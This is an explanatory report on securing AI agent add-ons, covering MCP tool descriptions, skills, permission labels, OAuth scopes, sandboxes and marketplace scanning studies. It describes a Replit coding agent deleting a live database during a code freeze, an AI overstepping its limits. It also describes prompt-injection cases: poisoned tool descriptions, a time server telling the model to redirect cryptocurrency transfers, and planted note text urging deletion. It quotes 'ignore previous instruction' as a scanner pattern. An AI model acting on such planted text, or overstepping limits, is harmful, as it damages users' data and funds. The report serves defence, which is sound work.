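Server instructions can matter more than a single tool description. Model Context Protocol (2025) explains that a client may put these instructions into the system prompt, the standing text that guides the model through a whole conversation. Users don't normally see them, but they can change which tools a model runs. The post describes a small test in Visual Studio Code, with 40 sessions in which a model reviewed code changes. In half the sessions, the server's instructions set out a preferred sequence of three tools. GPT-5 mini followed the sequence in eight of ten sessions with the instructions and in two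 of ten without them. Claude Sonnet 4 followed it almost every time either way.

The post recommends that clients show these instructions to users. It also advises developers to explain how their tools work together and to leave out marketing and general advice on how the model should behave. A reviewer can use the same standard. An instruction to call `search_notes` before `read_note` is fine, but the notes company has no reason to tell the model what tone to use or how to handle the user's email.

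### The directories' rules on text

OpenAI requires every tool to have a description of its purpose, when to use it, and any relevant limitations or side effects. The description must match the tool's schema and actual behaviour, and OpenAI may reject a plugin if the description leaves that behaviour unclear. Anthropic requires narrow, unambiguous descriptions that precisely match what the tool does, with no unexpected functions or promises of features that don't exist.

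Reviewers can find some errors by reading a tool's description and schema. If `search_notes` is described as returning only titles and identifiers, but its output schema includes the full text of each note, one of them must be wrong. Reviewers have to run the tool to find out whether it behaves as described.

Anthropic also bans hidden, obfuscated or encoded instructions, and requires all guidance for the model to be readable by people. OpenAI bans text that seeks secrets, overrides safeguards or conceals behaviour, even if it is encoded. Reviewers should check the raw definition as well as the listing page, because the page may not show invisible characters or comments that the model would still receive. Both companies restrict descriptions written to get a tool chosen over others, and Anthropic bars text that directs Claude to fetch instructions from elsewhere.

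OpenAI applies the principle of minimal data to results too. A tool shouldn't return session identifiers, timestamps or logging data unless the user's request strictly requires them. It also shouldn't ask for a precise location, because the system can share a coarse one.

### Generic executors

OpenAI requires a separate tool for each operation that the model can call. It specifically bans *generic executors* that reach operations the publisher hasn't individually exposed for review. The notes company could build one like this:

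```json
{
  "name": "run_operation",
  "description": "Run an operation of the notes service.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "operation": { "type": "string" },
      "arguments": { "type": "object" }
    },
    "required": ["operation", "arguments"]
  }
}
```

A second tool, perhaps called `find_operations`, would search the service's operations and return the name and schema of each match. The model would call `find_operations` first, then pass one of the names to `run_operation`.

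Developers have a good reason to want a generic executor. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the 2025 Model Context Protocol post notes that it has more trouble following instructions as that text grows. A service with 200 operations would normally add 200 definitions to the model's context before the user has asked for anything. With a generic executor, it adds two, and the model looks up other definitions only when it needs them.

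With `run_operation`, the reviewer can no longer see what the add-on does. The tool's definition looks the same whether the service can only search notes or can also delete them all. `arguments` accepts any set of values, so it could contain a `conversation` field that doesn't appear in the tool list. No single value of the read-only label is right for a tool that reads in one call and deletes in the next.

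Later changes would also be hard to notice. OpenAI keeps new tools in a published plugin unavailable until it has approved them, but a new operation behind `run_operation` isn't a new tool. The notes company could add `delete_all_notes` without changing either definition.

Anthropic's policy doesn't specifically prohibit generic executors, though a tool that can run anything would be hard to describe as narrowly as the policy requires. OpenAI's rule is also unclear for a tool like `execute_sql`, which is listed openly but accepts a whole query language. The guidelines don't specify whether each kind of query counts as a separate operation.

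Developers can save some context and still give every operation a definition that reviewers can read. GitHub's MCP server, for example, groups its tools into sets that users can enable separately, so the model receives fewer definitions at a time.

### Scanning whole catalogues

Tens of thousands of tool definitions are too many to read by hand, so researchers have tried to automate the work. In June and July 2025, Li and Gao collected 67,057 MCP servers from six catalogues. They then scanned servers from the four catalogues that only link to code hosted elsewhere (mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP). Over 99% of the servers in those four had their code on GitHub.

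Their scanner, MCPInspect, finds tool definitions without running the server. It converts each Python, JavaScript or TypeScript file into a syntax tree, a structured outline of the program, and looks for the standard ways of defining a tool. It then follows links between files to find the code behind each tool and records the tool's parameters and description. It extracted about 31,000 tools across the four catalogues.

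MCPInspect looks for security flaws using Semgrep, an existing program that searches code for risky patterns. It flagged 833 servers as vulnerable, including one that executed text supplied by the model directly as code. Li and Gao checked 41 of the flagged servers by hand and judged four to be false alarms. The flaws are mostly signs of careless programming and don't suggest malice.

The paper's 4.44% rate for mcp.so is the number of vulnerable servers divided by the number of extracted tools, so it isn't the share of servers with a flaw. Some entries also pointed to the same code, so the total of 833 may count some servers more than once.

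MCPInspect checks descriptions against a word list, looking for variations on "ignore previous instruction" and for labels meant to catch the model's attention, such as "important" in angle brackets. Only 18 servers had suspicious descriptions, and most of those servers were demonstrations of the problem, including one its author built for teaching. Five told the model to call other tools, which can go wrong when two servers offer tools with the same name.

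That low number is weak evidence that poisoned descriptions were rare. A word list finds only crude attempts, and Li and Gao don't estimate how many others it missed. The `conversation` field in the notes example contains none of the listed phrases or labels, so it would have passed. The scanner also couldn't extract tools that a program adds from a list at runtime. It flagged about 46 times as many servers for flawed code as for suspicious text, but the two checks differ too much for the ratio to show which problem is more common.

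## Declaring and enforcing permissions

The definitions of `search_notes` and `read_note` contain the notes company's claims about what its tools do. To find out what the tools can reach, the inspector has to separate three things that people often call "permissions". A *declaration* is the publisher's statement of what an add-on does or needs. A *grant* is what the user, an administrator or a connected service allows. *Enforcement* is whatever stops the add-on from going beyond the grant.

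Suppose the notes company declares `search_notes` read-only by labeling it that way. When the user signs in and approves read access to her notes, she grants that permission. The notes service enforces the grant if it refuses any request to delete a note under that sign-in. Of the three, only enforcement constrains a tool that misbehaves. The label could be false, and the user could approve far more access than a search needs.

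Add-on formats often include permission declarations that nothing enforces. People can easily mistake tool annotations and the `allowed-tools` field of a skill for enforced limits.

### Tool annotations

MCP defines four yes-or-no labels for a tool's behaviour. A server uses `readOnlyHint` to declare that a tool changes nothing, and `destructiveHint` to declare that a tool's changes may destroy something rather than only add to it. It uses `openWorldHint` for a tool that deals with an open-ended set of outside parties, and `idempotentHint` for one where a client can safely repeat the same call. If a server omits the labels, the client is supposed to assume the worst on all four. According to Model Context Protocol, many servers omit them, and clients vary in how strictly they apply those defaults.

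OpenAI requires publishers in its directory to set three of the labels explicitly, and gives a rule for each:

- **`readOnlyHint`** is true for retrieval, computation and previews that change nothing. It is false for a tool that changes outside data, saves a file, starts or queues a job, or sends something.
- **`destructiveHint`** is true for writes that may delete, overwrite, cancel, revoke access or send something irreversibly. It is false for read-only tools and for writes that only add.
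- **`openWorldHint`** is true for public or open-ended targets, including a read-only web search. It may be false for a tool confined to one private account, even if another company hosts that account.

If the notes company were planning two more tools, `create_note` and `delete_note`, it would classify them like this:

| Tool | `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` | `openWorldHint` | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
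| `search_notes` | true | false | false | Retrieves from one user's account |
| `create_note` | false | false | false | Adds a note and leaves the others alone |
| `delete_note` | false | true | false | Removes a note |

`delete_note` stays destructive even if deleted notes go to a trash folder, because OpenAI doesn't consider an undo function enough reason to set the label to false. `create_note` would become destructive if it replaced an existing note with the same title. An optional `overwrite` setting would also make it destructive, because OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* count irreversible effects that occur in only some modes. If `create_note` could also publish a note on a public web page, its `openWorldHint` would have to be true.

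`search_notes` may not count as read-only, because OpenAI includes writing logs among the actions that disqualify a tool. Almost every web service logs its requests, so very few tools would qualify under a literal reading. OpenAI presumably means only records that are part of what the tool does, such as a saved search history, but it doesn't state that limit.

The open-world label can also mislead, because a private account can contain text from strangers, such as a web page the user clipped or a note somebody shared with her. A client that relaxed its checks because `search_notes` sets `openWorldHint` to false could miss instructions planted in that text.

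Clients mostly use annotations to decide when to ask for confirmation. A client might run a read-only tool from a trusted server without asking, but show a warning before running a destructive one. An attacker can therefore use a false `readOnlyHint` to prevent the confirmation request that would have alerted the user. Model Context Protocol acknowledges that a server can claim to be read-only and still delete files. Its developer reference, *Class ToolAnnotations*, says that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. But according to the March 2026 post, most clients treat installation as the sign of trust, so they may trust a dishonest server's annotations as soon as someone installs it.

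OpenAI states that annotations "do not grant permission" and don't replace authentication, scope checks or human confirmation of irreversible operations. Its reviewers compare the annotations with what the tools do, and a mismatch is a common reason for rejection. If the server reports `readOnlyHint` as false, the publisher has to correct the server, because describing the tool as "functionally read-only" isn't enough. Anthropic also requires the read-only and destructive annotations in its directory.

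A Model Context Protocol interest group is considering six proposals for further labels. One, written by people at GitHub and OpenAI, covers how far a client should trust data and how sensitive the data is. The maintainers suggest asking whether a new label would still be useful if some servers got it wrong. If not, they argue, it belongs in a part of the system that can enforce it. By that standard, `readOnlyHint` can save users some clicks when the publisher is honest, but it can't protect their notes from a dishonest one.

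### The allowed-tools field of a skill

A SKILL.md file opens with a block of settings, which may include a list of tools. Willison (2025), a developer who writes about AI tools, quotes this example from the skill specification:

```yaml
allowed-tools: Bash(git:*) Bash(jq:*) Read
```

`Bash` runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, and `Read` opens files. The line covers any command that begins with `git` or `jq`, plus file reading. Most people would take it to mean that the skill can use only these tools.

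In practice, the client won't ask before using the tools on a skill's list. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, every other tool remains callable under the user's normal permission settings. A skill with only `Read` on its list can therefore still direct the agent to delete files, though the agent would ask the user first unless her settings already allow it. The pre-approval ends when the user sends her next message and returns if she or the agent invokes the skill again.

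A longer list in a skill's `allowed-tools` field gives the user less protection, because each entry lets the agent use a tool without asking for approval. Anthropic warns that a skill can use the field to grant itself broad access, and advises people to check it before running Claude Code in a repository that contains skills. Claude Code applies the field even during an automated run in a folder the user has never marked as trusted. Other clients may treat the field differently, because the specification calls it experimental and allows support to vary.

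Claude Code has settings that restrict tools. A skill's author can list tools under `disallowed-tools`, which makes them unavailable until the user's next message, but this depends on the author choosing to restrict them. Users and administrators can write deny rules that block a tool across all skills. Since version 2.1.282, an organisation can also make Claude Code ignore `allowed-tools` in project and personal skills.

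Skills are hard to restrict individually because the agent follows their instructions using the access it already has to files, the network and stored passwords. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes installing a skill as a grant of authority without any new privilege. The skill's author can now direct the agent, but the agent's access stays the same. An agent that can open the user's SSH keys (files that log her in to other computers) can open them on behalf of any skill she installs. If a skill turns that access against the user, the agent becomes a *confused deputy*, a program with legitimate access that someone else manipulates into misusing it.

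### How much skills can reach

Pandey and colleagues measured that reach for 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, 3,947 from skillsmp and 2,362 from ClawHub. They left out the most popular skills, which already get scrutiny, and those that nobody seemed to use. Between 28 July and 25 August 2026, a language model read every file in each package and recorded which capabilities the files implied. An agent then ran all but three skills in an isolated environment, and for most of them a model from a different company assessed the record of the run.

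Half the skills showed evidence of being able to run shell commands, 35% of reading files, 31% each of writing files and sending data over the network, and 13% of using credentials such as passwords and access keys. Seven in ten had at least one capability that the researchers class as elevated.

These figures are estimates from a model's reading, and the test runs don't confirm them. The agent used a shell with only about one skill in twelve. Pandey and colleagues attribute this to a single session exercising little of what a skill can do. In a smaller group with control runs, the agent also used a shell in every control, so the runs couldn't separate the skill's behaviour from the agent's own. Metano Labs, where three of the five researchers work, built and operates the scanner. Nobody outside the company has evaluated it, and the underlying scans aren't public.

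Of the 6,061 skills whose settings the researchers could parse, 770 (12.7%) listed tools in the `allowed-tools` field. The researchers compared these lists with the contents of the packages, using the five kinds of capability that both could express. The field cannot express access to credentials.

| Result among the 770 skills with a list | Skills |
|---|---|
| List matched the package | 166 |
| List only left out capabilities | 300 |
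| List only included unneeded capabilities | 147 |
| List did both | 157 |

Fifty-nine percent of the lists left out something the skill appeared able to do. Earlier studies of phone apps and browser extensions had found the opposite problem, with developers asking for more access than they needed. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. A phone blocks any access an app hasn't requested, so app developers have a reason to list everything, whereas a skill works the same if its developer leaves a capability out.

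Not every omission is a false statement, since an author who wants the user to approve each shell command should leave the shell off a list of pre-approved tools. The 59% figure is good evidence that the field can't serve as an inventory of what a skill can do, but weaker evidence that authors are careless or dishonest. The 304 lists with unneeded entries are more worrying, because those entries let a skill use tools without asking the user, even though it has no apparent reason to use them.

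The study's scanner also flagged 338 skills (5.4%) as malicious or suspicious. It flagged 315 of the 1,621 skills in the two highest bands for reach, leaving 1,306 unflagged. A marketplace that screens only for hostile skills would therefore pass most of the ones that could do serious damage if they contained a mistake or someone hijacked them.

Pandey and colleagues suggest that marketplaces work out a skill's capabilities from its files and check dangerous combinations most closely. In their sample, 397 skills could both use credentials and send data out. By another count, 628 had what the developer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources, and a way to send data elsewhere. An attacker who controls some of the text could use such a combination to steal the data, though the researchers didn't observe this in those skills.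 Both groups are small enough for people to review the skills by hand.

### OAuth scopes for remote servers

With a remote server, the user's data is usually in an account, and the service that holds the account can enforce limits on access. For this, MCP uses OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets users give an application access to their accounts without sharing their passwords. A *scope* is a named portion of that access, such as `notes:read`.

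For the notes plugin, the process would work like this:

1. The client calls the notes server without authorization. The server refuses, and its reply can name the scope that the client needs.
2. The client sends the user to an *authorization server*, where she signs in and approves the request.
3. The authorization server issues an access token, a string that the client can present as evidence of her approval.
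4. The client attaches the token to its calls. The notes server checks the token, including its scopes, before it acts.

Model Context Protocol (2026) allows one company to run both the authorization server and the MCP server, or separate companies to run them. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the MCP specification, compares the authorization server to a passport office and the MCP server to a bouncer who inspects the passport. Scopes are only as reliable as the MCP server's token checks. If the notes server accepted any valid token for any operation, a token with a read-only scope could still be used to write.

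The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients request only the scopes they need. But if the server's refusal doesn't specify any scopes, the client requests every scope in the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain the minimum for basic use, and the client can request more later if a task requires it. If the publisher lists every scope, this fallback makes the client request them all at the first sign-in. The inspector can compare the list with the plugin's tools. `search_notes` and `read_note` need `notes:read`, but a request for `notes:delete` would be hard to explain if the plugin has no tool that deletes anything.

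A narrow scope protects the user if the model makes a mistake or follows planted instructions. Suppose the company has added `delete_note`, and a clipped web page contains instructions to erase her notes. If the token only covers reading, the server would reject the call regardless of how the company had labelled the tool.

Scopes don't control what happens to notes after someone has read them. They also can't protect the user from the notes company, which checks the scopes. The company runs the server and stores the notes, so it could copy or delete them without a token. If an unrelated developer had written the plugin and needed a token from the company to reach the user's account, the scope would limit what that developer could do there.

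### Sandboxes for local servers

A local MCP server usually runs with the user's privileges. It can open the user's documents without a token because the operating system treats it like any other program the user has started. A *sandbox* is a restricted environment in which the server can reach only certain folders, network addresses and settings.

The two controls stop different harms:

| Harm | Read-only OAuth scope | Sandbox around a local server |
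|---|---|---|
| The model follows planted instructions to delete notes stored online | Stops it | No effect if the server may contact the notes service |
| A local server reads SSH keys from the disk | No effect | Stops it if the keys are outside the permitted folders |
| A local server sends data to an unknown address | No effect | Stops it if the address isn't permitted |
| The publisher misuses notes that it is allowed to read | No effect | No effect |

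A sandbox can also limit the damage from skills, but it has to enclose the whole agent, because the agent carries out the skill's instructions. Every skill in the session then has the same limits, so a skill that only formats text gets the access that another skill needs to publish a website.

### AgentBound

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) presents a permission system for MCP servers that resembles Android's. Each server comes with a policy file that contains a short description and a list of capabilities from a fixed vocabulary, which covers files, the operating system, networks, devices such as cameras, and a few other resources such as the clipboard. The file for a local notes server might list `mcp.ac.network.client`, so that the server can contact the notes service, and `mcp.ac.system.env.read`, so that it can read an access key from the computer's settings.

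The policy file lists only general kinds of access, so the user approves specific permissions when the server starts, such as network access to particular addresses and read-only or read-write access to particular folders. If the agent requests a kind of access that the file doesn't list, AgentBound stops the launch.

Few servers come with such a file, so the researchers also built a generator. A smaller OpenAI model reads the server's code and documentation and drafts five versions of the file, then a larger one merges them. The researchers ran the generator on 296 of the 300 MCP servers with the most GitHub stars in one catalogue and checked the results in two ways.

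The researchers sent 96 of the files to the servers' maintainers, and about three-quarters never replied. Seventeen maintainers accepted the file, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% matches 17 acceptances out of 21 final decisions, a small and self-selected group.

Second, two of the researchers wrote files by hand for 48 servers. The generated files agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 individual decisions, about 96%. That figure is inflated because most servers don't need most capabilities, and each correct omission counts as agreement. The generated list was identical to the handwritten one for 28 of the 48 servers. Most errors were needed capabilities left out, which would probably break a feature. Including an unneeded capability would be worse for security, since it would widen the server's access.

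AgentBound enforces permissions by running each server in a container built with Docker, a widely used system for isolating programs. Only the approved folders and settings exist inside the container, and a firewall blocks all network traffic except to approved addresses. AgentBound installs the server's package before it switches on the firewall, so malicious code that runs during installation might be able to send data out, though only from within the container. AgentBound currently offers fine-grained control over files, settings and the network, but access to a camera or microphone is all or nothing.

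In tests on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections, AgentBound blocked the attacks of eight and failed to block those of five. The last server combined several attacks, and AgentBound stopped only some of them. One of the blocked servers was a Google Maps server with harmless-looking tool descriptions, whose code secretly assembled a different network address and tried to send requests there. The requests failed because the container could contact only Google's address. The sandbox added a few tenths of a second to server startup and less than a millisecond to each operation, delays that users are unlikely to notice.

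The tests gave AgentBound an advantage it might not have in a real marketplace. The researchers wrote the policy files for ten of the servers themselves and used files generated from the harmless originals for the other four. A malicious publisher who wrote the file could list whatever permissions the attack required. The user or a reviewer would then have to notice, for example, that a maps server's file listed access to the user's private keys.

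### Containing add-ons or detecting bad ones

AgentBound is a good test of the argument that marketplaces should put more effort into containing add-ons and less into finding the bad ones. A scanner has to recognise that the hidden address in the Maps server is malicious, while a sandbox only has to check whether it is on the list of permitted addresses. A sandbox therefore also works on new attacks and on honest software that goes wrong. Bühler and colleagues mention a coding agent on the Replit platform that deleted a live production database during a code freeze. Denying the agent write access would have prevented this, but a scan for malicious code wouldn't have.

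Model Context Protocol reports that developers of autonomous agents consider confirmation requests a hindrance and already rely on sandboxes instead. It also recommends network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't leak data.

The main objection is that an add-on can misuse access that it legitimately needs. In one attack that AgentBound failed to stop, the description of a server that tells the time instructed the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to a particular address. The time server didn't open any forbidden files or contact any forbidden sites, and the model would have made the transfer through a separate wallet tool that was allowed to make transfers. The sandbox had nothing to block because each server stayed within its own policy.

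Legitimate access is often broad, too. Of the policy files generated for the 296 popular servers, 83% included outgoing network access and 74% included reading files. Many ordinary servers therefore have both capabilities needed to steal data. Restricting them to one folder and one address helps a great deal, but the address may well belong to the publisher, who could still receive data from that folder.

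Containment is still the better first defence against access that an add-on doesn't need, because it doesn't depend on anyone spotting the attack. But it can't stop a publisher from misusing the access that remains. The notes plugin has to read notes and send them from the company's server to the client. If the company kept an extra copy of every note, it would be using only the access its users had approved, so someone has to examine the company's conduct as well as the plugin's permissions.

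## Reviewing add-ons before they are listed

Few people will trace an add-on's publisher or read its schemas before installing it. Most rely on whatever checks the catalogue's operator made before listing it, which can range from checking a login to testing the add-on by hand. The large catalogues follow three admission models.

| | Open registry | Open publication with scanning | Reviewed directory |
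|---|---|---|---|
| **Examples** | MCP Registry | ClawHub since February 2026 | OpenAI's and Anthropic's directories |
| **What the operator checks first** | The publisher's login, the name and any package's ownership mark | The files, instructions and metadata in the package | The package, the tool definitions and how the add-on behaves in a test account |
| **Who checks** | Software | Scanners and a language model, with staff handling reports and disputes | Software and a review team |
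| **What a listing means** | Somebody who controls the namespace published this entry | Automated checks didn't judge these files malicious | The add-on passed the operator's tests and policy checks at the time |

### The MCP Registry

When the notes company publishes `com.example/notes`, the MCP Registry's software checks the login and namespace, and the entry goes public without anyone reading the tool descriptions. In their moderation policy, the registry's maintainers advise users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation" after publication too.

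The maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work. Spam includes the same server listed under several names, or a server that only returns marketing copy. They don't remove servers for having bugs or security vulnerabilities, or for duplicating other servers. The notes company's entry would stay up even if a researcher reported a flaw that let its customers read each other's notes.

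A removed entry gets the status "deleted", but its metadata normally stays readable. Other catalogues decide whether to drop their own copies. A publisher who thinks the maintainers made a mistake can appeal by opening an issue on GitHub.

The maintainers have little capacity for moderation, so they rely on package stores such as npm to catch bad packages and on other catalogues, such as GitHub's, to check more thoroughly. At best, every catalogue can draw on the same open supply of entries and apply its own standards. A hospital could list only the servers its security staff have tested, while a hobbyist site could list everything.

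The arrangement doesn't help much with the notes plugin. Its server has no package, so no package store examines it. If a user's client reads the registry directly, no other catalogue examines it either.

### ClawHub

OpenClaw, the open-source agent project behind ClawHub, introduced scanning in February 2026, the same month as the malware campaign. ClawHub computed a hash of each skill and looked it up at VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines. If VirusTotal had no analysis of the skill, ClawHub uploaded the whole skill, and a Gemini model examined what its instructions and scripts did. ClawHub automatically approved skills that the model classified as benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones.

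At that time the scan ran after publication. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, new releases now can't be found in search or installed until the checks pass. If the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or time out, ClawHub doesn't publish the release.

The current audit combines two outside scanners, NVIDIA's SkillSpector and Tencent's A.I.G, with ClawHub's own system, ClawScan. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, it mainly checks whether a release's name, summary, requested access and contents are consistent. If the notes company published a skill for its service, a request for the user's notes password would make sense, but a request for her SSH keys wouldn't.

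The audit gives each release a status:

- "Pass" means that the audit found no visible issue above low risk.
- "Review" and "Warn" ask the user to read the findings or take extra care, but the release may be legitimate.
- "Malicious" means that nobody should install it.

A separate risk level describes how much the release could do if it worked as intended. A skill that publishes to a user's website might be rated "Review" with medium risk only because it acts through that user's account.

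ClawScan doesn't execute the skill, according to ClawHub's audit pages, so it checks what the files contain but not what they do when run. A.I.G can't inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejects any skill that contains them until Tencent fixes this.

People mostly get involved later. Signed-in users can report a listing, and according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub may hide it until someone reviews the issue. If ClawHub blocks a release as malicious, the publisher can download the scan results, fix the problem and upload a new version.

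In *SkillProbe*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter automated audit on 2,500 ClawHub skills, and more than 90% of the most popular ones failed. Any one check in the audit's first stage could block a skill, so those that failed were not necessarily dangerous. Their more useful criticism was that ClawHub's scanning at the time couldn't determine whether a skill's documentation matched its behaviour. ClawHub's current question about fit partly addresses this, but a review that never runs the code can still miss a mismatch.

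The strongest argument for ClawHub's model is that any developer can publish and every release goes through automated checks. Outsiders can also test those checks, because ClawHub publishes its production scanner configuration and refreshes a public dataset of results every week. A judgement by a directory's review team is much harder to reproduce.

### Reviewed directories

Anthropic and OpenAI both require publishers to provide a test account, so that someone can try the add-on before it is listed. Anthropic reviews submissions for safety, security and compatibility, and keeps reviewing add-ons after listing them. Publishers must supply sample data and at least three working examples of prompts or uses. Anthropic also excludes some add-ons whatever their quality, including those that transfer money, serve advertisements or mainly generate images, video or audio with AI.

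OpenAI describes its procedure in more detail. For the notes plugin, it would go like this:

1. The company uploads the plugin as a ZIP file under its verified business identity. The public directory doesn't currently accept plugins that contain hooks.
2. OpenAI's software checks the listing details and scans any skills. It then connects to the notes server and records the definitions of `search_notes` and `read_note`, along with the server's general instructions.
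3. The company reads the automated findings. It has to fix set-up and validation errors, and the required skill scans must finish successfully. It can leave other findings for the review team to consider.
4. The company supplies a test account filled with sample notes. The login has to work immediately, without a code sent by text message or access to a private network.
5. The company adds five positive test cases, three negative ones, a video that demonstrates them and release notes.
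6. After the company has confirmed that it complies with OpenAI's policies, the submission goes to the review team, which sends its feedback by email.
7. If the team approves the plugin, the company chooses when to publish it. If not, the company can fix the problem and resubmit, or appeal by replying to the email with its reasons and any new information.

A positive test case describes something the plugin should do, with the user's prompt, the tools the model should call and the expected result. A negative case describes a request that the plugin shouldn't carry out, and what should happen instead. The notes company's cases might include these:

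| Type | Prompt | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | "What did the plumber say about the boiler?" | The model calls `search_notes`, then `read_note`, and answers from the note |
| Positive | "Find my notes about Antarctica." | The model calls `search_notes` and reports that there are none |
| Negative | "Delete my notes about the boiler." | The model explains that the plugin can't delete notes |
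| Negative | "Show me my colleague's private notes." | The model explains that it can reach only the user's own account |

These tests can reveal behavior that a schema doesn't show. If `search_notes` returned the full text of every note instead of the promised titles, a reviewer would see it in the results. OpenAI says its common reasons for rejection include incorrect test results, failed logins, and results containing personal data that the privacy policy doesn't mention.

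The tests are weaker against a dishonest publisher because the publisher writes both the prompts and the expected answers. The notes company would choose prompts its server handles well. Its server can also recognise the test account and behave better there than in a customer's. Reviewers can reduce the first problem by trying their own prompts, and the second by using an account the company doesn't know about, if the service lets anyone sign up.

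### What OpenAI doesn't promise

OpenAI's submission guide refers throughout to a review team, but its review requirements say only that OpenAI "may perform automated scans or manual reviews", so administrators shouldn't assume that a person has examined every part of a listed plugin.

OpenAI doesn't estimate how long it will take to review a new plugin or an update, and it doesn't accept requests to speed up a review. It also reserves the right to reject or remove any plugin at any time, for any reason and without notice, so a business that depends on the notes plugin could suddenly lose it even if the notes company had done nothing wrong.

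Approval covers the package and the definitions that OpenAI recorded, but the notes company still controls the server's code. OpenAI can also automatically approve later changes to the tools.

Even so, the case for this model is strong. It is the only one of the three in which someone outside the company is supposed to use the notes plugin before customers do, and OpenAI's directory also ties the plugin to a verified business. But this review delays listing, and a large catalogue needs many reviewers, so all three models rely on software to some extent. How much they can rely on it depends on how accurate the scanners are.

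### How often scanners agree

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills, using a snapshot from 31 May 2026. VirusTotal combines about seventy antivirus engines and looks mainly for known malware. A static analyser searches the files for risky patterns, such as commands that delete data. SkillSpector uses a language model, among other methods, to assess what a skill's instructions could lead an agent to do.

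At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the skills, or 52.8%. All three flagged only 468, or 0.69% of the whole collection. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% had a flag from just one scanner.

The researchers measured the overlap between two scanners by dividing the number of skills that both flagged by the number that either flagged. No pair scored above 10.4%. That maximum makes the scanners seem to disagree more than they did, because SkillSpector flagged almost half of all the skills and the static analyser flagged only 6.6%. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that the static analyser did, but even if it had flagged all of them, the overlap would have been just 13%.

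SkillSpector's high rate also explains most of the single flags, since it raised 91% of them. The comparison between VirusTotal and the static analyser is better evidence of disagreement. They flagged similar numbers of skills, 5,225 and 4,434, but both flagged only 586 of the same skills, or 6.5% of those flagged by either.

Koc and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the scanners checking for different things. Of the 206 skills with a final ClawHub verdict of "malicious", VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. Of the skills that ClawHub called "suspicious", SkillSpector had flagged 75% and VirusTotal 13%. One skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer got SkillSpector's maximum risk score of 100, but ClawHub judged it clean because the skill openly described what it did.

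These comparisons can't show which scanner was right, because a language model made the final verdicts and the researchers haven't yet published human labels to check them against. The researchers also work for NVIDIA and the OpenClaw Foundation, which build two of the systems involved. But the finding of low overlap doesn't depend on the verdicts, and an independent study had a similar result.

Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. Of the 8,402 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 6,032 were flagged by only one and 33 by all five. Across Skills.sh and ClawHub, individual scanners flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of the skills they examined. A reported figure such as "40% of skills are malicious" may therefore depend more on the scanner than on the marketplace.

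Operators who use several scanners have to decide how to combine the results. If ClawHub had sent a skill to human reviewers whenever any of its three scanners flagged it, the reviewers would have had 35,600 skills to read. If it had required all three to agree, they would have had 468, but judging by VirusTotal's findings alone, that rule could miss a lot of malware.

### Adding context to a flag

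Scanners usually examine a skill in isolation, which can make ordinary behaviour look suspicious. A skill that reads passwords is alarming on its own but makes sense as part of a password manager. The repository comparison by Holzbauer and colleagues, described earlier, added this context, and only 15 of the 2,887 skills still looked suspicious.

That 0.52% is a share of the skills that two scanners had already flagged, though the study's summary is easy to misread as meaning that 0.52% of all skills are malicious.

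The researchers also defined those 15 narrowly, as skills that fitted their repositories but whose repositories looked suspicious and weren't security tools. Another 121 skills had weak links to their repositories or came from immature ones. A cautious marketplace would want someone to look at those too, bringing the total to at most 136, or 4.7%. That is still a large reduction, and it cost about one US cent per skill.

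A marketplace could use this comparison to decide which flags people should read first, but not to clear a skill automatically, because an attacker can create a repository to match.

### Running the skill

Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology have shown that malicious skills can evade static scanners, which examine files without running them, as Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* reported. They also built SkillDetonate, a detector that runs each skill and monitors what it does.

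*Cloak and Detonate* (2026) describes SkillDetonate, which gives the skill to an ordinary agent inside an isolated environment. When the agent reads a sensitive file, such as one that holds passwords, SkillDetonate marks the data and follows it through other files, programs and the model's own text. It raises an alarm if marked data goes to an address that isn't on an approved list, or if the skill writes outside its permitted folders or runs a program from an untrusted source.

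Tracking where data goes reduces false alarms, because many harmless skills open a sensitive file or use the network. When the researchers turned tracking off, the share of harmless skills wrongly flagged rose from 2% to 16%, while detection of harmful skills hardly changed.

SkillDetonate caught about 87% of 622 malicious skills that researchers had collected from real marketplaces. The original collection had 703, but the team left out 81 whose harmful behaviour they couldn't reproduce in a single Linux environment. If SkillDetonate missed all 81, its detection rate would fall to about 77%.

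Most of the misses happened because the agent read a malicious instruction but didn't carry it out, so SkillDetonate had nothing to observe. Others happened because the skill needed a live website, an access key or an account that the test environment lacked. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), which describes another system that runs skills, also cautions that one run without malicious activity doesn't prove that a skill is benign.

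The 2% false-alarm rate comes from a separate set of 150 harmless test items, three of which SkillDetonate flagged. Three more false alarms would have doubled the rate. The items were also synthetic, and SkillDetonate may wrongly flag real skills more often.

Bhardwaj (2026) acknowledges the same problem with the SkillFortify scanner in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*. The scanner raised no false alarms on 270 harmless skills, but those skills were generated for the test. Real harmless skills would be a harder test because they often run other programs and contact the network.

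False-alarm rates vary widely between scanners. *SkillGate* (2026) compares three on the same 1,500 harmless skill files. ClawVet flagged 50.4% of them, SkillScanner 17.4%, and SkillGate, the paper's own system, 1.13%.

### What the error rates mean for human reviewers

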